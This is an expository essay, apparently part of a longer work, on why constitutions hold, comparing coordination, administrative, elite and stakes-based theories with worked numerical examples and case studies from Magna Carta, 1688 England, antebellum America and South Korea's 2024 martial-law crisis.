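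No rule can list every future dispute, so a buyer must be able to work out from published principles how a new case is likely to be decided. Hadfield and Weingast argue that buyers will therefore want to present their own evidence, hear the reasons for a decision and trust that it doesn't depend on who makes it. Pennsylvania's Council of Censors would not have earned that trust, because it was split into two fixed blocs.

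Only part of this list comes from the mathematics. The model shows that a clear, stable and accessible rule can sustain joint punishment if it suits both buyers well enough. The arguments for open procedures and neutral judges, and for the claim that people will tolerate little ambiguity, are informal.

### Elections, bright lines and standards

People know their own grievances against a government better than they know their neighbours'. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Hadfield and Weingast cite, argued that regular elections help citizens coordinate. A vote shows each of them how many others want the ruler gone. Everyone also knows when an election is due, so if the ruler cancels it, everyone sees at once that he has broken the rules and knows that the others see it too.

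Rigging an election can have the same effect if it is blatant. If officials announce the result before counting the votes, nobody needs an expert to explain what happened. Careful fraud is harder to coordinate against, because even people who are sure it happened don't know how many others believe it too. This gives a ruler who has lost his support a reason to prefer careful fraud to cancelling the election, and it gives his opponents a reason to insist on independent counts.

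A *bright line*, such as an election date, is a rule that people can apply without much judgment, while a *standard* requires more. A constitution might bar a president from serving a third term, which is a bright line, and from abusing his power, which is a standard.

If a president is sworn in for a third term despite a two-term limit, everyone can see that he has broken the rule. Suppose instead that he fires the head of the tax office, who was investigating his brother, and blames poor results. Two groups of citizens both think this is an abuse of power, but each sees only an 80 per cent chance that the other agrees. If a group must give up 5 sacks to resist and would save 6 by succeeding, it needs at least an 83 per cent chance that the other will join, so neither resists.

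Bright lines are easier to get around. The president could leave office after two terms, have his brother elected and keep command of the army as party chairman. Many people would see that he was holding on to power, but his supporters could truthfully say that he hadn't served a third term. The bright line would then make resistance harder to organise, because people would expect others to judge that he had kept to it.

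The standard might cover this manoeuvre, but only if people agreed that it was an abuse. A trusted court could help by giving everybody a clear ruling to act on. A president who fears such a ruling therefore has a reason to pack the court beforehand.

A bright line can also make a small breach worth resisting. Myerson, building on Schelling, describes two neighbours who pick fruit in a field with an old fence across it, each on his own side. One bush has grown through the fence. They may fight over it every day, even though neither gets its fruit, because each expects that if he gave way there, the other would claim the whole field. This is rational as long as the daily fighting does him less harm than losing the field would. Similarly, citizens could resist a president who stayed only six months past his second term, if they expected him to take their silence as permission to stay for good.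 But a bright line can still be unclear in places, as the fence is at the bush, and people may fight hard over those places.

### What a lasting constitution needs

Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast estimate in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (2012) that half of the democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 failed within sixteen years. Weingast and Sonia Mittal have argued that to last, a constitution must meet three conditions, which Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* calls the limit, consensus and adaptation conditions.

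The *limit condition* requires a constitution to lower the stakes of politics by restricting what any government may do. Landowners who expect a new government to raise their taxes slightly will probably accept losing an election. If they expect it to take their land, they may pay for a coup first. Even a clear rule against coups may not stop them, because they may break it knowingly. These limits also restrict elected majorities, and *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules* (Rodriguez and Weingast, 2025) discusses the old complaint that such limits are undemocratic.

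The *consensus condition* requires that citizens be able to agree on when a government has crossed a limit, so that they can unite to remove it. In *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015) describe this as creating focal points for coordination against officials who transgress. Without these focal points, a ruler can break the rules when his opponents are likely to disagree about whether he has crossed a limit.

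The *adaptation condition* requires a constitution to cope with shocks, such as new technology or a changing population, while still meeting the other two conditions. *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* (Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, 2010) shows how the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, failed to adapt. Congress depended on the states for money, and each state had an incentive to hold back and let the others pay. In 1781 Congress asked for the power to levy a 5 per cent duty on imports, but an amendment needed the approval of every state, and Rhode Island's refusal blocked it. Reformers knew what was wrong but couldn't fix it within the rules, and in 1787 a convention abandoned the Articles.

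*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, a study covering independent states since 1789, also proposes adaptation as one defence. In its theory, ambitious executives are the greatest danger to a constitution, especially in a crisis. Strong enforcement can stop them, and a constitution that is easier to adapt gives them less reason to overthrow it.

But a constitution can also be too easy to change, because people who make sacrifices to defend a rule want it to last. A formal amendment procedure helps because everybody can see when the rule has changed. If the president can get an amendment whenever he likes, though, he can abolish the ban on third terms before he runs for one.

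### Would any prominent rule do?

If a rule works because people expect one another to act on it, an unjust rule might work just as well as a just one. Myerson largely accepts this. His island has equilibria in which everyone gives way to a bully, and others in which members of a higher class always claim the prize and those of a lower class always leave. He argues that societies with some system of authority will tend to survive and spread because they waste less on fighting, but a society with a rigid class system would have the same advantage.

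Hadfield and Weingast see it as a weakness that earlier coordination models, including Weingast's own, could describe a consistent dictatorship as well as the rule of law. In their model, a rule must not only be prominent but also protect everyone whose help is needed for punishment well enough to make helping worthwhile.

That still allows a great deal of injustice, as they acknowledge. Suppose A and B belong to the elite, C is a peasant, and a boycott by A and B is enough to deter the seller. The rule can then treat only wrongs against the elite as violations and still hold. If the seller might have only B and C as customers in the next period, C's boycott could matter too, and the rule would have to protect C. In this model, whether the rule protects people depends on whether others need their help, not on how strong their moral claim is.

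The Takings Clause of the United States Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property. Jacobi and colleagues argue that its text was designed to lower the stakes of politics and to give citizens a focal point for resisting attacks on their property, including slaves. The clause could therefore reassure slaveholders and help them coordinate resistance, while it treated the people they enslaved as property to be protected from seizure.

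Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, judge that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on slavery. They say self-enforcing democracy returned after the Compromise of 1877, but only "for white males". So a constitution can pass their test of stability while leaving most adults without its protection.

Hadfield and Weingast also suspect that a government able to impose everything by force could do without general rules and open procedures, because it wouldn't need ordinary people's help. If they are right, excluded people can gain protection by making their cooperation necessary, for instance by organising so that they can withhold their labour or taxes. How far a public rule protects people would then depend on whose cooperation the ruler and his opponents need.

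## Rival views: officials, elites and the balance of power

In Weingast's game the ruler takes the grain himself. A real ruler has to send people to collect it, and he needed supporters to come to power. Some scholars think these officials and supporters, rather than citizens at large, hold him to the rules. Others point to what a party loses by giving up power, or to the organisations and habits that develop around institutions.

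### The people who carry out the orders

González de Lara, Greif and Jha (2008), in *Self-enforcing Constitutions and Economic Prosperity*, start from the fact that a ruler can do very little by himself. He relies on *administrators*, by which they mean anyone who carries out his military, financial or legal decisions. These include armies, militias, feudal lords, self-governing cities, clans and tax farmers (private collectors who buy the right to gather a tax). The ruler can't commit an abuse that his administrators refuse to carry out.

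Officials are better placed to resist than ordinary citizens. People who march against a ruler face his whole police force, but if the police refuse to obey, he has lost the people he would have sent to punish them.

In Weingast's account, citizens use a public rule to work out when to resist together. González de Lara and colleagues think instead that a group usually gains administrative power first, and that rights and seats in an assembly follow. A king who can't collect taxes without the towns avoids much conflict by giving them a say over taxes, and the charter that grants it records a dependence that already existed. The published version of the argument, *The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, calls such constitutional rules "manifestations of equilibria".

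This would explain why so many constitutions have no effect on how rulers behave. It also leads González de Lara and colleagues to different advice. They say nobody knows when a new rule will change what citizens expect of one another, so they would rather reformers changed who does the work of administration. In the United States, they point out, the states, school districts, local police forces and even private firms, which collect taxes for the government, share this work. A president who refused to leave office would have to persuade enough of them that they would be better off cooperating, even though each expected the others not to.

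Officials who receive illegal orders from a ruler also face a coordination problem, which is central to *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn, 2013). In the paper's theory, an official deciding whether to obey such an order considers whether he will be punished for it after the ruler has gone, and what his colleagues will do.

Suppose a ruler orders his officials to jail opposition leaders without trial. An official who obeys gets a bonus worth 10, but loses 50 if the ruler falls and a new government prosecutes those who obeyed. An official who refuses alone loses a job worth 20. If almost everyone refuses, the ruler can't dismiss them all. The ruler has a 30 per cent chance of falling if most officials obey and an 80 per cent chance if most refuse.

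| What the other officials do | Average result if he obeys | Result if he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −5 | −20 |
| Refuse | 10 − 0.8 × 50 = −30 | 0 |

Each official does best by doing what the others do. A law against detention without trial may matter a great deal, even if few citizens have read it, because it helps officials predict which orders their colleagues will refuse and which ones a later government will prosecute. So written law can still be important in a theory where officials, rather than citizens, keep the ruler to the rules, though González de Lara and colleagues give it a much smaller role.

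González de Lara and colleagues accept that relying on administrators has a weakness, which is that administrators defend their own rights. In Venice and England, the main cases, those who controlled the administration also used it against people who didn't. The researchers want reforms that make administrators strong against the centre while keeping their interests in line with the citizens', but admit that this is "easier said than done". They have no theory of when powerful administrators will share their rights with new groups, and they leave open whether the account holds for modern states. Their account also depends on the ruler needing people who can refuse, so it would matter less if he could give those people's work to obedient AI systems.

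### Why a ruler might want to be removable

A would-be king promises land to anyone who will fight for him. Once he has won, he no longer needs most of the fighters and would rather keep the land. If they foresee this, they won't fight, and he never becomes king. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that leaders solve this problem by giving their supporters the power to depose them.

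In his main numerical example, the ruler of an island collects revenue of 90 a year. A challenger arrives every five years on average, and the two sides fight. Captains lead each side, and the side with more captains is more likely to win. For each captain, the danger and trouble of a battle are equivalent to losing 5.

Suppose each side has 30 captains, and so an even chance of winning. If the ruler pays each of his captains 2.5 a year, a captain's position has a present value of 10, allowing for future battles. A captain who fights gives up 5 for a half chance of keeping that position, which is just enough to make him fight. The ruler pays out 75 a year and keeps 15, which makes his own position worth 100.

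Now suppose the captains never talk to each other. If the ruler stops paying one of them, that captain deserts, and the ruler's chance of winning the next battle falls from 50 per cent to about 49. But the ruler saves 2.5 a year, and his position is now worth about 115. He gains again by cheating a second captain, and a third. Those who remain can't see the army shrinking, so they would go into battle at odds they would have refused if they had known them. Captains who foresee this won't join him.

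This is why the supporters must be able to communicate. One captain's desertion is too small a loss to deter the ruler, so the others have to hear about it and react. Each captain also needs to know how many of the others remain before he can judge his own chances. They can learn both at a royal court, where the leading supporters meet regularly. Even a captain's unexplained absence warns the rest that something is wrong. A captain has no reason to invent a complaint, since that would destroy a position worth 10 to him, but one whom the ruler has already cheated has nothing left to lose by complaining.

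But talking may not be enough. In what Myerson calls a *weak court*, the captains can only desert. If the ruler cheats them all, he keeps the full 90 a year until the next challenger arrives and beats him. That is worth 360 to him, compared with 100 if he pays them. In a *strong court*, captains who lose confidence in the ruler depose him at once, so he would get nothing by cheating and he pays them.

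| Kind of leader | What follows if he cheats a captain | Largest rival force against which he can recruit anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute, with no court | That captain deserts | About 12 captains |
| Weak court | All desert before the next battle | About 16 captains |
| Strong court | All depose him at once | About 38 captains |

In this example, leaders who are free to choose the size of their forces end up with 30 captains each. Against a rival of that size, neither an absolute leader nor one with a weak court can recruit anybody. Weingast's ruler would prefer to be without the threat of resistance, but Myerson's leader needs it because it makes people believe his promises.

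The captains also face a coordination problem, because nobody wants to join a leader whom nobody else will join. If fewer than about six captains faced 30, even the island's entire revenue wouldn't compensate them for the risk. Myerson also accepts that the supporters could settle on a different equilibrium, in which they ignore complaints from certain people. If they regard someone as an outsider, the ruler can cheat him without losing their trust. Like Weingast's trigger strategies, the model shows that a limit on the ruler can hold, but whom it protects depends largely on what people expect.

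This arrangement can help enforce a written constitution. If a leader has repeatedly promised his supporters that he will respect the constitution, breaking it may alarm them as much as if he had cheated one of them. The public may then benefit from the constitution's limits without having to enforce them.

How many people get such protection depends partly on how the insiders share the spoils. A single leader can recruit a new captain by paying him just enough to make him fight. If the captains rule as equals, each new one gets a full share, so they prefer a smaller group. Against a rival force of 30, they would choose a group of 22, and if every side were ruled this way, each would end up with 18. Myerson argues that military competition has often pushed states to extend political rights to more people, because people rarely make sacrifices for a regime they can't hold to its promises.

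Stalin and Ivan the Terrible are difficult cases for this theory because both terrorised their own courtiers. Myerson replies that a tyrant can do this by spreading so much suspicion that nobody dares to coordinate against him. But he argues that the tyrant's early supporters would not have helped him if they had known what was coming, so he treats such tyrannies as exceptions in which those supporters made a mistake. That is a fair reply about how tyrants rise, but it helps less with a ruler already in power, because the model takes the court as given and doesn't explain what stops him from breaking it up.

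Meng offers a partial explanation in *Accessing the State*. She argues that institutions constrain a dictator only when they give other elites access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers and leaves him less control over power and resources. He could easily dissolve a council whose members command nothing, but dissolving one whose members run the army and the treasury would be dangerous.

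Elites may also have reasons to keep the ruler strong. Ertürk (2019), in *Elite Collective Agency and the State*, points out that they compete with each other and need someone to punish those who break their agreements. But a ruler who can punish one of them may be able to rob them all. Ertürk's answer is that a threat is believable only if the ruler wouldn't lose too much by carrying it out, and the elites together can affect how much he would lose. He can easily punish one lord for raiding his neighbours if the other lords comply, but trying to seize everyone's estates may ruin him if they all defy him. So a ruler can be strong when he acts for the elites and weak when he acts against them, provided that they stick together.

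### When losing is bearable

A party that loses a democratic election has to leave office or stay out of it, though it may have enough armed supporters to refuse. The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that the losing party complies because it may win later. In Levinson's summary of the argument, two parties that take turns in office and would both suffer from violence can do better over time by accepting defeat.

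Whether a losing party accepts defeat depends on how its prospects from waiting compare with its prospects from fighting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a term in office is worth 100 to a party, a term out of office is worth nothing, and any benefit is worth 80 per cent as much if it comes one term later. A party that has just lost expects a 40 per cent chance of winning each later election, so its future is worth 160 if it accepts defeat. If it fights, it has a 50 per cent chance of ruling permanently, which would be worth 500, but it loses 120 from the fighting whether it wins or not. Fighting is therefore worth 250 − 120 = 130, which is less than 160, so the party does better to accept defeat.

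| Situation | Value of accepting defeat | Value of fighting |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 160 | 130 |
| Chance of winning later elections falls to 30 per cent | 120 | 130 |
| A term in office is worth twice as much | 320 | 380 |
| A term in office is worth half as much | 80 | 5 |

Doubling the value of office makes both choices more valuable, but it raises the value of fighting more because the cost of a war stays the same. That supports the limit condition, since a loser has less to fear when the winner can take less.

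Alberts and colleagues apply the argument to countries leaving authoritarian rule. The old elite may still be able to stage a coup, so the new constitution has to leave both the old elite and the democrats better off under democracy than after a coup. Many successful transitions involved *countermajoritarian* rules, which limit what an elected majority can do. Some gave the old elite's supporters more seats than their numbers justified, and some created an upper house that represented regions or gave certain groups a veto.

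Rodriguez and Weingast use this to challenge people who want fewer limits on majorities. They argue that a government more responsive to the majority can do more to its opponents, which raises the stakes and makes the constitution less stable. They conclude that supporters of majority rule should welcome limits that protect groups able to disrupt the constitution, because a constitution that soon fails helps nobody. Weingast (2015), in *Capitalism, Democracy, and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, adds that markets need secure property and enforceable contracts to thrive, and that these too require limits on what politicians may choose. He was answering Robert Dahl, a leading theorist of democracy, who thought the United States Constitution was not very democratic.

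An obvious objection is that this argument rewards people for being dangerous. It gives a veto to a landowner with friends in the army but nothing to a farm labourer who couldn't overthrow anyone. *When Should the Majority Rule?* makes a more careful objection. It accepts that liberal democracy needs some countermajoritarian rules, and counts unelected courts and protections for civil liberties among the many institutions that limit majorities. But it argues that other such rules distort political competition and may make democracy less legitimate, and that treating all these rules alike leads people to defend outdated ones. It recommends a "robust but minimalist countermajoritarianism".

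The numbers above support this distinction. A rule that stops any government from seizing land lowers the stakes for whichever party loses, whereas a rule that gives one party extra seats raises its chance of winning at the other's expense. If a party with most of the votes sees its chance of winning fall from 60 per cent to 30 as a result, it does better to fight. So even someone who cares only about stability has a reason to be wary of malapportionment, though it may be worth the risk if the old elite is more likely to rebel than the majority.

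### Groups and habits

Levinson also argues that a rule may last because too many people have arranged their lives around it. This is the most sceptical part of his argument, since it can explain why limits hold with hardly any reference to the constitution's text. Writing the rules down is neither necessary nor sufficient, since, as he observes, Britain manages largely with unwritten conventions, while politicians in some other countries mostly ignore their official constitutions.

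He accepts that coordination and the prospect of future cooperation can get an institution started. Once it is running, people invest in it. Political parties organise themselves to suit a federal system or a particular voting method. Campaigning groups hire lawyers and learn how to win in court. They would lose much of that investment if somebody abolished the federal system or ignored the courts, so they resist, even if they would have preferred a different system at the start.

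Institutions can also create their own defenders. Levinson gives the example of the American tax deduction for mortgage interest, which gives homeowners and lenders a strong reason to protect it. Similarly, once a group has the vote, it won't vote to give it up, and neither will the politicians who depend on its support. Habit also protects institutions, because after enough time people may stop thinking of an arrangement as something they could change.

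This helps answer Levinson's question to Madison about why rules on the structure of government should be sturdier than rights on paper. His tentative answer is that people care about structures mainly for the decisions they produce, and each structure produces many decisions that nobody can predict. A party that hates a court's ruling on taxes may still want the same court when it next loses an election. A right to low taxes has more predictable winners and losers, so the losers know they would gain by attacking it. This is only a difference of degree, since the mortgage deduction is a policy rather than a structure and has still proved very hard to remove.

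Levinson gives constitutional text the most credit where a rule is specific and the stakes are low, such as how long a president's term lasts or how many senators each state has. Most people care more about having these questions settled than about the exact answer, so a written answer prevents a lot of fighting. He is more doubtful about the text's influence on the rest of constitutional law, much of which is only loosely connected to it.

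His account seems strongest for old constitutions. A new one has few organisations that depend on it, so it needs some other protection in its early years. The process he describes can also protect a breach. If a president sets up an unlawful security agency and nobody stops him, ten years later its thousands of employees, and the contractors who need its business, will defend it for the same reasons that other people defend the courts.

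### What would tell the views apart

Weingast's citizens, Dragu and Polborn's officials and Myerson's captains all have to predict what others like them will do. The accounts differ on which of these groups matters, and the difference should be visible when a ruler openly breaks a rule.

Suppose a president cancels an election. If clerks and soldiers refuse his orders before crowds gather, that favours the administrators' account. If they obey until huge crowds gather, and then desert where the crowds are largest, that favours Weingast's. But officers may refuse early because they expect crowds to come, so it would be more telling if officials refused where they had no reason to expect protests. Myerson's account would gain support if a ruler wronged the general public for years without trouble and fell soon after cheating one of his inner circle. It would lose support if tyrants who abused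 their inner circle still found willing supporters against one challenger after another.

Another disagreement is whether a constitution's text changes anything. If González de Lara and colleagues are right, a shift in administrative power should come first and the new rule afterwards. If the coordination view is right, a clear new rule should sometimes change a ruler's behaviour even when nobody has gained soldiers or offices. *Constitutions as Credible Constraints on Despots* (2024) takes a position in between. Its model assumes that a constitution can't stop a leader from ignoring the legislature, but it can give legislators a reason to oppose him when he does, so he has more to lose by ignoring them. A president who takes great trouble to amend a term limit when he could ignore it presumably thinks the text matters to somebody whose help he needs. His effort alone doesn't show whether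 he is worried about voters, judges or generals.

If Levinson is right that constitutions hold mainly because of groups and habits, an old unwritten convention that many people depend on should hold better than a clear written rule that nobody depends on yet. Constitutions should also become less likely to fail as they age. But a falling failure rate wouldn't prove him right, because the weakest constitutions fail first, which would lower the rate even if none grew stronger with age.

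The stakes account raises the question of whether a country could do without punishment if its governments had little enough to gain from breaking the rules. In the resistance game, a one-in-four chance of joint resistance was enough to deter a ruler who stood to gain 2 sacks, and a one-in-13 chance is enough if he would gain only half a sack. Smaller gains therefore reduce the threat needed to deter him, but he would still take the half sack if there were no chance of resistance.

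Lower stakes can even weaken the threat of resistance. In the election example, the party out of office would fight if the government cancelled all future elections, because fighting is worth 130 to it and waiting would be worth nothing. If a term in office were worth only 40, fighting would leave the party worse off than giving in, and the government could cancel the elections safely. In Alberts and colleagues' model, each side must also be able to punish the other for breaking the bargain, and they don't claim that low stakes alone are enough. To show that they are, one would need evidence of governments that kept leaving office on time when they had little to gain by staying and nobody could have forced them out.

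## What constitutional crises show

When a ruler openly breaks a rule, we can see who resists and how soon. England in 1215 and 1688, the United States before its civil war and South Korea in 2024 are useful cases because there is unusually good evidence of who did what. But the sample is lopsided, because a ruler who expects to lose usually doesn't break the rules, so there are few records of the cases where the threat of resistance worked best.

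### Magna Carta and the twenty-five barons

King John lost Normandy to the French in 1204 and spent the next ten years extracting money from England to win it back. *Political and Institutional Development in England* (Koyama 2026) describes how John took hostages, imprisoned people and burdened his barons with debts that threatened their estates. In 1214 his side lost the decisive battle at Bouvines. The next year the barons renounced their loyalty, seized London and made him accept a charter of 63 clauses at Runnymede.

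In clause 61 of Magna Carta, King John agreed that the barons would choose twenty-five barons from among themselves to enforce the charter. If he broke it, the twenty-five could seize his property, and anyone who wished could swear an oath to help them. The clause gave his subjects a named body to declare a breach and permission for anyone to help resist it. Three months later the barons were accusing John of breaking his promises, and the country was back at war.

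In *An economic analysis of Magna Carta*, Leeson and Suarez (2016) ask why the 1215 charter failed so quickly when the 1225 version lasted. They draw three conditions for a self-enforcing constitution from the work of Weingast and others. Its limits must be public and clear to both ruler and subjects, both sides must gain from it, and it must protect every group whose help a rebellion would need. This list differs slightly from the limit, consensus and adaptation conditions.

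The 1215 charter met the last condition, since it covered barons, clergy, knights and towns, and many of its clauses protected all free men. But it was vague on the points that mattered most. John promised to abolish "evil customs" in the royal forests without listing them, and to return property he had taken "unjustly", which left the twenty-five to decide what counted as unjust. The barons may well have agreed among themselves, but the king disagreed with them, so each side could accuse the other of cheating. Few people elsewhere could judge between them, because copies reached only a handful of communities.

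John didn't gain much either. He accepted the terms while the barons held his capital, and clause 61 let them overrule him. The resistance game shows how such a strong remedy can backfire. An even chance of joint resistance was enough to deter a ruler who got 6 sacks of grain by keeping to the rules and could take 12 by breaking them. If keeping to the rules had been worth only 2 sacks to him, because a committee could take his castles whenever it ruled against him, he would have broken them unless the chance of resistance was at least five in six.

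John died in 1216, and the guardian of his nine-year-old son, Henry III, reissued the charter without clause 61 or the clauses on seized property. A separate Charter of the Forest set out the forest rules in 1217. In 1225 Henry needed an army to defend his lands in France. His barons agreed to pay for it if he reissued both charters under his own seal, and he did. Officials had orders to read the text aloud in the county courts. Leeson and Suarez conclude that this version met all three conditions and constrained the government.

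They assessed the conditions knowing which charter had lasted, and the text wasn't the only thing that changed. The king whom the barons hated had died. The rebels also turned down the 1216 version, which had already dropped the clauses that caused the trouble, and accepted a slightly modified one a year later when they were about to lose the war. That suggests the fighting strongly influenced their decision. The charter's success was also limited. Koyama points out that later kings could govern for long periods without calling Parliament, which left armed revolt as the only answer to royal misconduct, and that five of them lost their thrones by violence in the late Middle Ages.

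The revolt of 1215 began before Magna Carta existed, so the charter could not have coordinated it. Leeson and Suarez suggest that a charter granted by Henry I in 1100 may have given the rebels a shared idea of their liberties, though it doesn't seem to have restrained anyone. Koyama emphasizes the support barons could give one another. He and two colleagues assembled data on every English baron of the early thirteenth century and found that a baron was more likely to join the revolt if rebels in his family network held more castles. Rebellion was also less dangerous than it sounds. Feudal custom let a lord formally withdraw his loyalty, and no English earl was executed for open rebellion between 1076 and 1306. This evidence favours the theories in which armed elites who know each other hold a king to his promises. Magna Carta seems to have mattered more afterwards, in settling what the promises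 were.

In the same period, a public text did nothing to help England's Jews. In 1201 John confirmed a charter that let them hold land, own movable property and travel freely. In 1290 Edward I expelled them. Leeson and Suarez note that barons requested the expulsion and consented to a new tax in return. This was divide and conquer, except that the beneficiaries proposed the deal. The deal also shows that the barons' own protection was working, since Edward needed their consent to the tax.

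### The king who wronged both parties

England in 1688 is Weingast's own example. Around 1680 the Whigs tried to keep James, the king's Catholic brother, from inheriting the throne, and the Tories defended his right to it. When the Whigs failed, the crown, with Tory support, purged many of them from public life. James became king in 1685 with the support of a Tory Parliament, but then turned on the Tories too. He gave Catholics offices that the law barred them from holding, ejected the fellows of an Oxford college, and enlarged the army from about 9,000 men to more than 30,000. In June 1688 seven leading peers invited his Protestant son-in-law, William of Orange, to invade. William landed in November with a Dutch army, James's commanders deserted, and James lost his throne.

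In Weingast's reading, the king could wrong the Whigs as long as the Tories backed him, and fell once he had wronged both. The settlement of 1689 then set out the acts that would unite the parties against a future king. Weingast returned to the case in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (2005) as one of his main examples of a constitution formed out of a crisis.

Koyama's data on members of Parliament support the first half of this claim. He coded the careers of 750 men who sat in the parliaments of the succession crisis, and 228 of them also sat under James in 1685.

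| Party of members who sat in 1685 | Supported the revolution | Opposed it | No recorded position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 Tories | 22 | 18 | 26 |
| 36 Whigs | 15 | 1 | 20 |

More Tories supported the revolution than opposed it, even though their party had fought for James's right to rule. But they were badly split, and many left no record of which side they took, so they hardly resemble the group in the model, which makes decisions as a single actor.

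The trigger strategies don't fit well either. Under those strategies, the Whigs should have refused to help the Tories, who had at best stood aside when the crown purged the Whigs, but they helped anyway. Their behavior fits the other equilibrium that Cason and Mui's payoffs allow, in which subjects tolerate the oppression of one group but resist together when the ruler attacks both. So although 1688 is good evidence that a ruler who loses his beneficiaries is in trouble, it does little to show that beneficiaries defend victims.

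Two other things helped the parties combine. One was the birth of James's son in June 1688. Until then Protestants could wait for James to die, because his heir was his Protestant daughter Mary, William's wife. Afterwards they faced a line of Catholic kings and had much less reason to wait. The other was William's army, which made rebellion less dangerous for the English and which the resistance game leaves out. *The Glorious Revolution of 1688*, an online encyclopedia article, explains that the Dutch faced war with France and feared that James would join the French side.

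Historians have criticized the second half of the reading, about the settlement, much more strongly. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argued that the new institutions changed how the government behaved. They said Parliament gained a permanent role and the right to audit spending, judges became independent of the king, and the Declaration of Rights set conditions that would trigger his removal. Pincus and Robinson's *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, a chapter first circulated in 2011, checks these claims against the record and finds that very little in the formal rules was new. A statute of Edward III had already called for a parliament every year. Parliament had put financial oversight into a tax act in 1624 and had abolished the king's special courts in 1641. The execution of Charles I in 1649 had already shown the dynasty that subjects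 could remove a king.

Much did change in practice. The Declaration asked only for frequent meetings, but Parliament has met every year since 1689, and its sessions became almost twice as long. Pincus and Robinson think the revolution was a turning point because Parliament could now enforce existing laws. They also argue that party ministries began to initiate policy in place of the king's private advisers. But Whigs and Tories loathed each other for decades afterwards, so the new order didn't rest on a calm consensus about the limits of government.

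Some economists also doubt that the revolution of 1688 was a turning point. Koyama cites work by Gregory Clark showing that returns on English farmland hardly moved during the civil war or the revolution, which is odd if property had been insecure before 1688. Other studies found that the government's access to credit either improved before the revolution or took decades to improve after it. Murrell (2009), in *Design and Evolution in Institutional Development*, even writes of the "insignificance" of the English Bill of Rights. *The Political-Economic Foundations of Representative Government* (2019) credits the rise of landowners who earned their living from commercial farming and didn't depend on royal favours, rather than a clever compromise between rival elites. By contrast, Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, defends 1688 as a real break, but points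 to different reforms from those North and Weingast emphasised.

The coordination view is compatible with the finding that the rules were old, since an old rule becomes effective if people start expecting each other to defend it. But the text of the rules then can't explain why people started expecting this in 1689. A simpler explanation is that William needed taxes for his war with France, and only Parliament would grant them. One historian whom Pincus and Robinson cite attributes the regular parliaments to this need. If that is right, González de Lara and colleagues describe the settlement more accurately than Weingast does, because the king first became dependent on Parliament, and this made the old promises enforceable.

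### Slave states and free states

The United States provides an example of an unwritten limit. The Constitution of 1787 gave slaveholders a good deal of protection by leaving slavery to state law, stopping Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and counting three-fifths of the enslaved population when allotting seats in the House of Representatives, which gave the slave states extra members. In *Institutions and Political Commitment* (2002), an unfinished book manuscript, Weingast argues that these provisions would not have stopped a determined antislavery majority. Slaveholders were reassured instead by an informal rule that slave states and free states should be equal in number.

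Each state has two senators, so equal numbers of free and slave states let either side block a national law it hated. The balance was first reached in 1796, at eight states each, and Congress then admitted new states in pairs until 1850. Anyone could see a breach coming by counting the states on each side. Weingast thinks the veto also calmed the North, because most northern politicians saw little point in attacking slavery when they were bound to fail.

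The balance rule came under strain whenever the country had to decide what to do with new territory. In the crisis of 1818 to 1820, Congress kept the balance by admitting Missouri as a slave state and Maine as a free one. The crisis of 1846 to 1850 was about land taken from Mexico. Weingast says the compromise of 1850 also preserved the rule. That is harder to accept, because California entered as a free state with no slave state to match it, so the compromise at best preserved the hope of restoring the balance later.

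That hope failed in the 1850s. Cotton was so profitable that slaves became too expensive to use in the West, so new slave states were unlikely to form there. Immigration made the North grow faster than the South. Democratic leaders tried and failed to bring in Kansas as a slave state. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 on a promise to leave slavery alone where it existed but to stop its expansion. Even if slaveholders believed him, he couldn't bind the next president, and they no longer had a veto in the Senate. Eleven of the fifteen slave states seceded.

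The arrangement was self-enforcing only for the people it included, and it rested on slavery. By 1860, nearly four million people in the country were enslaved. They had no vote and no say in what counted as a transgression, and their numbers gave extra seats in the House to those who enslaved them. The law treated them as property throughout the decades that look stable in a history of the Constitution.

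The case supports explanations based on the balance of power and the stakes of politics more than one based on joint resistance. In the resistance game, A and B help each other against a common ruler, but neither side here was expected to do that. Each had its own veto and kept it as long as it had the numbers. The breakdown followed a change in those numbers, as the theory predicts, but it came ten years after the veto was lost.

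Mittal and colleagues, including Weingast himself, read the Civil War differently. In a footnote, they describe it as a clash between two incompatible visions of the Union and not a constitutional failure as such. In a preliminary draft, *On the Nature of Limits in the Concept of Limited Government*, Wallis (2017) offers another reading. He dates effective limits on American government to the 1840s, when states began to make their legislatures pass general laws that applied to everybody. Businesses that no longer depended on political favours then had a reason to defend the rules. This resembles Levinson's account of how institutions acquire defenders, but the new defenders didn't save the Union in 1861.

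### Six hours in Seoul

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing his government and sympathising with North Korea.

| Approximate time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10.30 pm | Yoon announces martial law |
| 11 pm | The army command bans all political activity, including the Assembly's |
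| Around midnight | Troops reach the Assembly; members climb the fences to get in, staff barricade the doors and crowds gather outside |
| 1 am | The Assembly votes 190 to 0 to demand an end to martial law |
| 4.30 am | Yoon announces that he will lift it |

The constitution contained both a standard and a bright line. The standard allowed martial law only in war or a similar national emergency, and a determined president can argue about what qualifies. The bright line required him to end martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members demanded it, which meant 151 votes in the 300-seat Assembly. Once the Assembly had those votes, soldiers could know that the president had to back down without judging whether there was an emergency. Troops soon began to leave the building.

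Eighteen of the 190 came from Yoon's own party. But most of the party boycotted the first impeachment vote on 7 December, which failed because too few members voted. A week later, enough of them supported impeachment for it to pass with 204 votes. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon on 4 April 2025, and in February 2026 a Seoul trial court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection.

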